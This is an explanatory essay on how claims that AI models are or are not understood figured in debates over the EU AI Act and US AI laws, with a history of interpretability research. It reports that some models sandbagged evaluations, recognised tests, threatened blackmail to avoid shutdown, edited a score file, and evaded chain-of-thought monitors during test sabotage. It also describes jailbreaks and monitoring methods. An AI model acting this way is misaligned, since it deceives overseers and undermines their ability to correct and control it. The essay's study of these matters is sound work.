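# Claims that AI models are or are not understood, as arguments for and against AI oversight laws

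## What the claims say and how they are used in arguments about law

Between 2023 and 2025, legislators in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington debated the European Union's AI Act, two California bills and several attempts to stop US states from enforcing their own AI laws. Some researchers, company executives, investors and campaigners told them that nobody understands how the most capable AI models work, while others said that researchers had already solved that problem or soon would. People used these claims to argue for positions ranging from compulsory safety testing to no special rules at all.

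### Why a visible machine can still be a mystery

The models in question are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. The computer converts the words of a question into numbers, multiplies these by other numbers (the model's parameters, or weights), adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. At the end, it turns the last set of numbers back into words. Developers start with random parameters and run an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts them to make the network slightly better at a task, such as predicting the next word of a text, so no programmer chooses the final values. This training produces a file of numbers, and whoever has the file can read every number and recompute every step. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters for download, so anyone with enough hardware can do this.

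Reading a language model's parameters does not explain them. *A Guide to AI Interpretability* (2025), by the US policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), contrasts language models with WordNet, a 1995 database in which people recorded by hand that "car" and "automobile" are synonyms. Anyone can look up why WordNet connects the two words. A language model also connects them, but the connection is spread across a great many parameters that also serve other purposes, so no one can look it up. Reading 70 billion parameters at one per second would take a person more than 2,000 years and teach them nothing about cars. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out that even people who could in principle understand such a system cannot in practice work through so many weights and connections.

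The claim that "nobody understands these models" is true in a narrow sense. Engineers know how the arithmetic runs and how training adjusts the parameters, since they designed both. But they often cannot explain why a model gave a particular output for a particular input, or why its training data produced those particular parameters. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) credits the researcher Anders Søgaard with naming these two gaps inference-opacity and training-opacity. Interpretability research tries to close them by studying a model's internal workings.

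### One bad answer, three kinds of ignorance

ARI gives the example of a healthcare chatbot that reassures a user when it should flag a serious symptom. Suppose a man types that he feels pressure in his chest and pain in his left arm, and the chatbot tells him to rest.

Model opacity means that people can see a network's numbers and its output but cannot say why the numbers led to that output. For example, a company's engineers can rerun every multiplication behind a sentence and still not know why the network produced it.

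Suppose the company tested the chatbot on 500 descriptions of heart attacks before the launch, found that it missed 40 of them, and told neither the patient nor any regulator. This is developer secrecy, which means withholding facts that someone already knows.

The man's family may also want a reason, and if they ask the chatbot, it will write a fluent paragraph about muscle strain. Explainability is the ability to give an affected person or a user a reason for an output, whether or not the reason reflects what happened inside the model. For systems that score or classify people, the reason often comes from a second, simpler model that engineers build to mimic the first. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* cites, objected in 2019 that "explainability" is a misleading word for this. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) goes further and says these simpler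 models give an "ersatz understanding" that can make an opaque system look transparent.

Secrecy and opacity also need different remedies. A legislature can end developer secrecy by ordering the company to hand over its test results, but it cannot order anyone to explain what nobody understands. Publishing the program does little to help the patient either. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) concludes that source code contributes little to an explanation in many situations. And if scientists solved model opacity, secrecy would remain. For this reason, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) treat the two as separate problems in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review that governments began at a 2023 summit. Developers know what data they used, what went wrong during development and how their models did on internal tests, and they keep much of that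 information private.

The phrase "black box" covers both secrecy and inscrutability. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, quote legal scholars who complain that in stories about AI the box is a trade secret, or inscrutable, or both. Alondra Nelson, a scholar at the Institute for Advanced Study, suspects that AI companies confuse the two deliberately. In the abstract of Harvard's 2026 History of Science Frederick A. Jakobiec Public Lecture, she argues that they blur the line between what more research could reveal and what is inherently unknowable, so that a choice to keep quiet looks like a technical fact. One account of her argument, *When the “Black Box Problem” Becomes the Default Message*, lists unpublished safety-test findings and internal monitoring logs among the information that companies withhold. It is hard to establish from companies'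 public statements whether they blur the line on purpose. Whatever the motive, Cofone and Strandburg advise distrusting claims of technical opacity as an excuse for silence, because a developer can describe a system's training data and objectives even if nobody can explain its individual outputs.

### Testing mandates and disclosure mandates

Most of the laws in dispute relied on testing mandates, disclosure mandates or both. A testing mandate is a legal duty to evaluate a model for dangerous behaviour or capabilities, or to have others do so. Testers give the model many prompts, including some they have designed to get round its safeguards, and record what it does, which doesn't require examining its internal workings. A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to publish or report information about a model, its risks or the company's safety practices. Much of the argument over such laws is about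 whether this information should go to the public or only to a government body.

The two overlap, since a law can require a company to publish its test results. But a law that only requires disclosure covers only what the company has found out. If nobody tested the chatbot on questions about heart attacks, the company has no results on them to publish.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. In food law, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Duties to assess risks, report incidents and document safety plans count as process regulation. A law that also forbids releasing a model after a bad test result is substantive, and opponents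 of testing bills often had such a ban in mind.

### Five arguments

Claims about understanding entered the debates as parts of arguments, and speakers usually left out a premise that their conclusion needed.

| Argument | What the speaker states | What the argument also needs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| For testing | Nobody can say why models produce their outputs, so dangerous behaviour may come as a surprise. | Tests can catch dangerous behaviour in a machine that nobody understands. | The law should require tests. |
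| For waiting | Nobody can say why models produce their outputs, so rules written now may miss their target or do harm. | Delay costs little, and the missing knowledge will come without the rules. | It is too early to write rules. |
| From solved opacity | Researchers can now explain how models work, and people wanted special rules because models were black boxes. | No other good reason for the rules remains. | Special rules are unnecessary. |
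| From coming understanding | Researchers will soon be able to explain how models work, and good rules depend on that knowledge. | The understanding will arrive before serious harm does, and disclosure is protection enough until then. | Governments should fund research and require only disclosure. |
| For understandable alternatives | Systems exist whose reasoning people can follow, and those whom a decision affects ought to be able to follow it. | The understandable systems do the same job about as well. | The law should require them. |

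People use the claim that nobody understands AI models to argue both for testing and for waiting, so the claim alone does not give a senator a reason to vote either way. The two camps disagree about how much tests can reveal and how much harm delay would do.

The evidence on tests is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense. Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, and in experiments some have performed worse when evaluated than at other times. A failed test is therefore good evidence of danger, but a pass is weaker evidence of safety, partly because models are opaque. If nobody can explain why the chatbot handled 500 cases correctly, we can't be confident that it will handle the next one correctly. Testing is still useful for finding problems, but passing a test does not prove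 that a model is safe.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". Acting on thin evidence may produce ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for better evidence may leave society exposed. Casper and colleagues try to resolve this by distinguishing substantive regulation from process regulation. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation. But they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation, because duties to test, document and report produce the missing evidence. This seems right, though it depends on their judgement that such duties are light. They support that judgement by noting that the largest developers had already publicly promised to do the most burdensome of these things, which is weaker evidence that the duties would be light for small developers.

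In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. This claim is easy to confuse with the argument for waiting, but it is about harm, and it could be true or false however well scientists understood the models.

### What understanding would change

The argument from solved opacity rests on a factual premise that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz asserted in 2023. Even if it were true, understanding and testing would still be separate sources of assurance, and people who run dangerous machines generally want both. Engineers can explain why a wing lifts and at what load it will break, but aviation authorities still require tests before an aircraft carries passengers. Tests check whether the engineers' understanding is correct, and they expose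 manufacturing faults and problems in conditions the designers did not foresee. Conversely, regulators will approve a drug based on trial results even if nobody can fully explain how it works.

Other reasons for rules would also remain. Cofone and Strandburg cite drug approval and nutrition labels as rules that exist because buyers cannot judge what they are buying. A seller's perfect knowledge of the product does not help the buyer. Bengio and colleagues write that competition rewards companies for releasing models quickly, and that much of the harm falls on third parties.

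Still, if inspectors could look inside a model and show that it contained no mechanism for, say, deceiving its users, legislators could reasonably require fewer tests. Showing this would take much more than explaining some of what the model does. According to *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026), how to make credible claims that dangerous mechanisms are absent is still a largely unsolved problem, even for models whose weights are public.

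This also bears on the argument from coming understanding, which depends on when that understanding arrives. The previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) left open whether interpretability would become useful enough to substantially inform the training and testing of models. *Brokerage in the Black Box* treats opacity as an enduring property of large models. ARI comes close to the argument's conclusion, since it recommends public money for interpretability research and standardised disclosures about what developers know of their models' internals. But it considers comprehensive interpretability unlikely and wants partial tools because partial insight is better than none. Anyone who argues that the law should require *only* disclosure has to explain what protects people in the meantime, given that the developers do not know the answers either.

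The argument for understandable alternatives works best for systems that decide on loans. A bank can use a neural network, or it can use a short table of points for income, debts and missed payments, which a refused applicant can check line by line. Cofone and Strandburg note that choosing the more explainable model often reduces performance only slightly, though the loss varies, and that whoever builds the system makes that choice. The argument assumes that a readable system can do the same job, which is not yet true for chatbots. WordNet, for example, is readable but cannot hold a conversation. ARI attributes language models' capability to the same tangled statistical associations that make them hard to read. A law that allowed only readable systems would, for now, in effect ban general-purpose chatbots.

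### How to tell whether a claim moved a legislator

A claim can be well argued and change nothing, so its influence needs evidence of its own. Three kinds are available in public records.

An official document may cite the claim. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), for example, quotes the international review's passage on the "evidence dilemma". A citation shows that the drafters knew of the claim, but they may have made up their minds first and looked for support afterwards.

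A bill's text may change after somebody makes the claim, but the timing alone is poor evidence that the claim caused the change, since a bill under negotiation changes for many reasons at once. The evidence is stronger if the new wording is close to the speaker's, or if a committee's analysis links the amendment to the testimony.

Finally, a legislator may give the claim as the reason for a vote, or a governor may give it as the reason for a veto. When Newsom vetoed one of the California bills in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". A stated reason is the most direct of the three kinds of evidence, but also the easiest to give for show. Casper and colleagues contend that calls for more evidence are often a pretext for delay, and they set quotations from the AI debate beside testimony on tobacco from 1965 to show the similarity. The comparison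 shows that such calls can be a pretext, but not whether they were one in any particular veto.

All three leave out what happens in private meetings and contain little about the volume of submissions. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the evidence in public comments to US federal agencies. It describes a form of "information capture" in which regulated companies gain control over a decision by submitting large amounts of technically complex material. Agencies collect those comments in a formal procedure, but a senator who is told at a dinner that scientists now understand how AI models work doesn't have to record it.

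## What researchers could show about the inside of models, 2023 to 2026

Whether the senator at that dinner heard the truth depends on when it took place. In the autumn of 2023, researchers could name patterns inside a language model that was too weak for practical use. By the summer of 2026, they could identify some of the concepts active inside commercial models. Much of this research came from Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic had full access to its models, which outsiders lacked, and a commercial interest in how the results looked.

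### October 2023: one layer of a tiny model

A network's layers contain units called neurons, each of which produces one number for every piece of text the network processes. The obvious way to study a network is to collect the texts for which a particular neuron produces a large number and look for what they have in common, but often they share nothing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

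They suspected a cause they call superposition. Text contains more useful patterns than a network has neurons, so training spreads each pattern over several neurons and reuses those neurons for other patterns. This causes little confusion as long as the patterns rarely occur together. For instance, Korean and Arabic seldom appear in the same sentence, so one neuron can help represent both.

To separate the patterns, Bricken and colleagues trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on the numbers inside the first. The procedure goes like this:

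1. The researchers run a great deal of text through the model. For each token (a word or piece of a word) they record the numbers that the neurons produce. Their model had 512 neurons in a single layer, and they used 8 billion of these lists of 512 numbers.
2. The first half of the autoencoder, the encoder, turns each list into a longer one, with 4,096 entries in the version they studied most. Each entry gives the strength of one "feature".
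3. The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original list. Every feature has its own fixed recipe of 512 numbers. The decoder multiplies each recipe by the feature's strength and adds up the results, so that $x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$. Here $x$ is the original list, $f_i$ the strength of feature $i$, $d_i$ its recipe and $b$ a constant list.
4. Training reduces two things at once: the error in the rebuilt list and the total strength of the features. The penalty on strength pushes most features to zero for any given token, which is why the autoencoder is "sparse".
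5. People look at the texts that activate each feature and try to give it a name.

Researchers interpret the features only at the last step, so the names they assign need checking. One feature seemed to stand for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. When the researchers switched the feature off, the model got worse at predicting Arabic text, which is good evidence that the model was using it. One of the team also scored a sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He could form a specific and consistent guess about what the typical feature represented, but no guess about the median neuron.

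Bricken and colleagues say the question they were least able to answer was how much of the layer's behavior the features explained. Their figure of 79% is based on the model's "loss", which is roughly how badly it predicts the next token. Suppose a model has a loss of 3.0, and deleting its layer of neurons raises the loss to 4.0. If researchers keep the layer but replace its numbers with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them, the loss is about 3.21, so the features have recovered 79% of the layer's contribution.

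Recovering 79% falls far short of understanding 79% of what the model does, because the rebuilt numbers depend on every feature, including any that people can't interpret. The missing part is also likely to be the hardest, because the researchers expected a long tail of rare features, with each further gain requiring more of them. An autoencoder with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%, but people would then have to interpret all those features to understand one layer of a model that could barely write.

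Anthropic announced the paper in a post that either side of a hearing could have quoted. It wrote of neural networks in general that "we don't understand why those mathematical operations result in the behaviors we see", and that this makes it hard to certify a model as safe. It also wrote that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was "engineering rather than science". This was an uncertain forecast about models many times larger than the one in the paper. Eight months later, Anthropic's researchers recalled a major concern that the method might not scale to the best models at all.

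### May 2024: millions of features in a commercial model

The method scaled, at least partly. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic's customers were using at the time. They recorded the model's activity at one point halfway through the network and trained three autoencoders on it. The largest had about 34 million features. Around 65% of these never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving about 12 million that did. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the recorded activity.

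Some of the features matched abstract concepts, such as security flaws in code, flattery or deception. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the researchers had trained the autoencoder on text alone. They could also change the model's behaviour by fixing a feature at an unnaturally high value. Claude ordinarily refused to write a scam email, but wrote one when they turned up a scam-email feature. When they turned up a flattery feature, it congratulated a user on inventing the phrase "stop and smell the roses".

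Templeton and colleagues warned against treating this work as a tool for inspecting models for deception, as a legislator worried about deceptive machines might. A model trained on novels and news reports will contain some representation of lying, but they pointed out that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. They also had not found most of the model's features. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short, and that finding the rest with the same method would take far more computing power than training Claude had taken. They had no independent way to judge whether a feature was correct, and a list of features does not explain how the features work together to produce an answer.

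"Scaling Monosemanticity" listed, as a question for future work, which features had to be active or inactive for Claude to give advice on making chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The researchers hoped that somebody might one day show that suppressing certain features gives "high assurance" that the model will not help. A regulator would very much like to have such a result, which in May 2024 was still a goal for future research.

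*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, written by an outside reader, praised the work but expressed concern that naming features after the texts that activate them most strongly gives "a false sense of security". According to these notes, most of the time when the Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues themselves found that the feature was also weakly active for other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The label therefore fits strong activations but is much less reliable for weaker ones. An inspector could not, for the same reason, treat weak activity in a feature called "deception" as reliable evidence of deception.

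### March 2025: some explanations, and doubts about the main tool

Anthropic next connected features into explanations of particular answers, using diagrams called attribution graphs. Each graph covers a single prompt. Its points are active features, and its arrows show how strongly one feature contributed to another on the way to the output. Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* notes that Anthropic's researchers used the graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found that the same prompt in three languages led to similar internal steps, and they traced how the model planned rhymes and solved problems that need several steps of reasoning.

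The graphs brought researchers much closer to explaining why a model gave an answer. But the researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and said that the examples they published were the successes. They also chose the prompts themselves, and these may not resemble what the public types into a chatbot. Even a good graph covers only one response to one prompt.

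In the same month, Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published discouraging results on sparse autoencoders. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who worked on interpretability there, reasoned that if the tool really found the concepts inside a model, it should help with some practical task. They chose detecting when a user asks for help with something harmful. They trained detectors on the internal activity of Gemma 2, one of Google's open-weight models, and tested them on jailbreaks (tricks for getting round a model's safeguards) that they had kept out of the training examples.

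The rival method was a linear probe, which multiplies each number inside the model by a weight, adds up the results and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. The weights come from labelled examples, and nobody needs to know what the numbers mean. The probes were nearly perfect, even on new jailbreaks. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. Detectors that used about 20 features fit them well enough but did clearly worse on new jailbreaks. Further training on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

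Smith and colleagues therefore gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. They did not dismiss the tool, which had helped them find formatting quirks in their own data that would have misled the probes. They said this one experiment would not have been enough to change their plans, but other groups were getting similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that adding autoencoders to simpler detection methods brought no consistent improvement, and its summary for lay readers includes the statement about language models that "we really have no idea how they work". In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew in advance, and found that the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Artificial data may differ from the inside of a real model, so the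 9% figure should not be applied to Claude, but the result makes it harder to take a tidy-looking feature at face value.

Probes give useful warnings based on a model's internal activity without explaining why the model behaves as it does. A law could therefore require developers to monitor that activity well before anyone can explain the behavior.

### July 2026: words that a model does not write

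Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a different technique, the Jacobian lens. A small change to the numbers at a layer in the middle of a model would make each word in the model's vocabulary slightly more or less likely to appear, either immediately or later in the text. The researchers calculated these effects and averaged them over 1,000 prompts. They can use the averages to translate the model's activity at any moment into a ranked list of words it is disposed to produce, whether or not it goes on to produce them.

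Anthropic's own summary, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes a test in which researchers gave Claude a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and it answered "8". The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it partway through the network. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". In another test they replaced "France" with "China", and the answers to questions about the capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match. These experiments are better evidence than labels alone because they show that the patterns affect the output.

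The patterns the lens picks out represent a few dozen concepts at a time and make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers removed them, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it almost lost its ability to reason in several steps. In its basic form, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the network. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it "only approximately and incompletely captures" the structure they are looking for. *J-Space* (2026), an article on the developer site Hugging Face, complained in response to headlines about reading Claude's mind that people had heard this several times already. Anthropic released its code and helped set up a demonstration on open-weight models, so outsiders can check at least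 some of the work.

The most interesting experiment for lawmakers concerns safety tests. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model working as an email assistant finds out that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some earlier Claude models had threatened to blackmail him. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed the patterns connected with being in a test and ran the scenario again, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Suppressing those patterns may also have disturbed other things, so the experiment does not prove that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well only because it was in a test. But it shows how studying a model's internals can make a test more informative.

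There is less evidence that such work affects whether a model is released. In one scenario from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model entered the false values. Anthropic presents this as an example of what the lens can catch, but does not say that the result affected its decision to release the model.

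### September 2026: written reasoning becomes harder to monitor

Developers also have an easier way to monitor models, which requires no knowledge of the network's internals. Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and monitors can check this text for signs of misbehaviour. This works only as long as the written steps reveal what the model is going to do, and the people who rely on the method have known this for some time. Gizmodo (2026) reports that several OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, signed a 2025 paper that called the method valuable but "fragile".

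OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra was harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what appeared in its chain of thought and was less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage. The technical document released with the model, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

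Most of this evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors, so it shows what Astra can do but gives little indication of how often it does so unprompted. OpenAI also found no sign of hidden messages in the written reasoning, and it judged Astra better behaved than Sol overall. Astra was the most capable model OpenAI had ever broadly deployed, and OpenAI could see less of its reasoning than it could with earlier models. OpenAI released it with additional monitoring and said the results showed the need for ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. This is a clearer case than Opus 4.6 of a developer weighing what it could see of a model's reasoning at the time of release.

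Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more computation before the model produces any words. According to Fortune (2026), some outside experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying this design and taking it further, until people could not follow the models' reasoning at all. They did not necessarily think that the loops made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. These fears are predictions, but Astra's test results are already evidence against the idea that people's ability to see inside AI models can only improve with time.

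### What a witness could truthfully have said

| Date of testimony | What the evidence supported | What went beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | Researchers have found many features that people can name in one layer of a tiny model, and hope to do the same in large ones. | The method works on the models that people use. |
| Summer 2024 | Researchers have extracted millions of features from a commercial model and can change its behaviour by adjusting some of them. | Inspectors can look inside a model and tell whether it will deceive people. |
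| Mid-2025 | Researchers can trace some of the steps behind some answers, but experts disagree about how useful their main tool is. | A company can explain any answer if a regulator asks. |
| Autumn 2026 | Researchers can detect some concepts that a model uses but does not write down, including signs that it has recognised a test. | A company can show that a model contains no dangerous mechanism. |

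Witnesses who told legislators between 2023 and 2026 that nobody fully understands these models were right. The claim that nobody knows anything about what happens inside them was an exaggeration by the end of 2023, and a much greater one by 2026. Andreessen Horowitz's claim that the problem had been solved would have been false in any of these years.

The work of 2026 gives developers better ways to catch a model misbehaving, and testimony that omits it is out of date. But it does not explain in general why a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) acts as it does, since the lens leaves more than nine-tenths of the activity unexplained. The work's most useful result for lawmakers came from rerunning a safety test that the model had already passed.

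## The EU AI Act: opacity as a reason for rules, and the 2023 dispute over foundation models

The European Commission, the EU executive body that drafts its laws, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. ChatGPT did not exist yet, and the Commission had in mind software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or reads medical images. One of the main reasons for the proposal was that people could not understand how some of this software worked.

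### Opacity as an obstacle to enforcement

In its impact assessment for the proposal, the European Commission traced the problems with AI to five characteristics: opacity, complexity, continuous adaptation, autonomous behaviour and dependence on data. It defined opacity as "Limited ability of human mind to understand how certain AI systems operate". The Commission said that the more of these characteristics a system had, the more likely it was to become a "black box", meaning that even the most advanced experts had a limited ability to monitor it. The claim about opacity was accurate for neural networks, and the Commission was right to limit it to "certain" systems because the proposal also covered much simpler software.

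The Commission argued mainly that opacity makes existing law harder to enforce, because authorities can't get the evidence they need. For example, EU law already forbids employers to discriminate. If a company's software ranks a woman's job application last, an authority has to find out how the software produced that ranking to decide whether she suffered discrimination. If nobody can tell, the authority may be unable to prove a breach, and the ban does little for her. The Commission also mentioned one direct danger, that a "backdoor", a hidden way into a system, is harder to detect when the system is opaque.

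Many of its examples, though, were about developer secrecy or poor record-keeping. The Commission pointed out that rejected applicants usually do not know that an employer used AI. It blamed the authorities' difficulties partly on the lack of a law requiring companies to keep proper documentation. It also cited a 2017 Italian judgment that describing an algorithm's steps was no substitute for disclosing its instructions, which somebody had and could have handed over. Legislators can fix problems like these without any progress in interpretability.

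Most of the remedies were similarly practical. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) set requirements for data quality, documentation, information for users, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, and let companies choose the technical means of meeting them. The Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification could add up to €7,500. Most companies selling stand-alone systems would check their own compliance, but remote biometric identification systems would need an outside check. A job applicant assessed by an opaque hiring tool would depend on tests run by the tool's maker, and on inspectors who could at least demand the records afterwards.

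### What the law requires when nobody can explain a system

The final Act divides most duties between providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, which use it in their work. A bank that buys credit-scoring software is a deployer. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, lending, education and policing, as well as safety components of certain products.

The Act begins with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the legislators' reasons and are not binding on their own. In the 2021 draft, a recital said that opacity could make some systems "incomprehensible to or too complex for natural persons". The final wording, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 72*, is milder and refers to "concerns related to opacity and complexity". It still gives opacity as a reason to require transparency, and it says that deployers should be able to understand how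 a high-risk system works. The drafters kept this reason through three years of negotiation, which is fairly good evidence that they took it seriously.

Three articles turn the reason into duties, and each asks for less than the recital suggests.

Article 13 requires providers to make a system "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must supply instructions that cover, among other things, the system's accuracy, known risks and limitations. The instructions must also describe any technical features that help explain the system's output, but only "where applicable", so this requirement apparently doesn't apply to systems without such features.

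Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee, including by disregarding the output or stopping the system. The 2021 draft said that these people should be able to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. The final version requires that they be able to "properly understand" the "relevant" ones, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. This change made the duty possible to meet, because nobody fully understands a large neural network, but a loan officer can learn how often one is wrong and for which customers.

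Article 86 gives people seriously affected by certain decisions the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. If a bank refuses someone a loan because of a neural network's score, it has to say that the score was a factor and what the other factors were. It is less clear whether the bank must also explain why the score was low.

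The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with a similar question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case under the EU's data protection law. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles behind the result, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that the explanation might say how far different personal data would have changed the result. An engineer can find this out by entering a higher income and running the program again, so a decision can be explained even if it came from a neural network that nobody can interpret. Such an explanation may be enough to let a customer correct a mistake.

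The Act allows a company to use a system that nobody can explain, but the company has to test it, document it, warn deployers about its weaknesses and let a person overrule it. Legislators could have accepted the argument for understandable alternatives and required banks to use readable scoring systems, but they did not.

It is still uncertain how much explanation the transparency duty requires. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, identified open questions about how companies should apply Article 13. According to Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, companies that follow certain technical standards will be presumed to comply, but standards bodies were still developing them. The meaning of "sufficiently transparent" therefore depends largely on the committees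 of engineers who write these standards.

The Act does more about secrecy than about the difficulty of explaining a model's outputs. *High-risk AI transparency?* argues that the Act puts into practice "qualified transparency", in which companies must open their systems to regulators but can keep trade secrets from the public. This may well help an inspector who suspects that a company has hidden a bad test result, but an inspector with every document may still be unable to tell why the network ranked one applicant below another.

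### How foundation models entered the bill

The 2021 proposal classified systems by their intended use, which works poorly for a model that can write poems, computer programs and medical advice. Such models were called "foundation models" in the 2023 debates and "general-purpose AI models" in the final law. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, describe how the bill came to cover them. The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, added a first article on general-purpose AI in 2021. It largely exempted such systems unless someone used them for a purpose the Act already covered. The Council's later drafts were stricter. In June 2023 the European Parliament, which shares the power to pass EU laws with the Council, went further and proposed duties for the developers of all foundation models.

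One of those duties, in Parliament's Article 28b, required developers to achieve "appropriate levels" of several qualities, including predictability and interpretability, and to involve independent experts in assessing them. No company could have complied in 2023 if "appropriate" meant that engineers could explain what a commercial model did. If it meant as much as the science of the day allowed, the duty would have required very little at first but might have required more as research advanced.

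Parliament, the Council and the Commission then negotiated a common text in meetings called trilogues. After the trilogue of 24 October 2023, they seemed close to agreeing on light duties for all foundation models and heavier ones for the most powerful. France, Germany and Italy turned against binding rules for the models at a meeting of a Council technical committee on 9 November. Parliament's representatives reportedly left two hours early because there was nothing more to discuss.

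| Text | Main duties for developers of foundation models |
|---|---|
| Parliament, June 2023 | For all models: reduce foreseeable risks, test, document, register, and achieve "appropriate levels" of interpretability and other qualities. |
| Spanish presidency of the Council, 5 November | For all: technical documentation and proof of copyright compliance. For the most powerful: registration, risk assessment and audits as well. |
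| France, Germany and Italy, 18 November | For all: a code of conduct and published data sheets, with no sanctions at first. |
| Commission, 19 November | For all: model cards describing how the model works. For those with "systemic risk", initially measured by computing power: further monitoring duties. Non-binding codes of practice for guidance. |
| Final Act, 2024 | For all: documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data, with an exemption for some open-source models. For those with systemic risk: testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity. |

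The dispute lasted until the final weeks of negotiations. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that a meeting on 27 November ended without progress. Parliament's negotiators were willing to accept a code of conduct as long as models that posed systemic risks also faced binding rules on evaluation and testing. The Spanish presidency, which spoke for the governments, said it would not go beyond codes of conduct. The negotiators reached a deal on 9 December. According to European Sources Online, Parliament endorsed it on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May.

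### "The inherent risks lie in the application"

France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper, summarised in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, that the risks come from how AI systems are applied and not from the technology itself, so the law should regulate uses. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models. Developers would follow a code of conduct and publish model cards with technical information, intended uses and the results of studies on bias. A European body would draw up guidelines, and companies would face sanctions only after repeated breaches of the code.

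A government does not need to understand how a model works to argue that the risk depends on how the model is used. The paper did say that model cards should contain the information needed to understand how a model functions, but its examples included the number of parameters, the intended use and the results of tests, none of which explains why a model gives a particular answer. The governments were asking companies to disclose facts they already had, and did not claim that researchers understood the models' inner workings.

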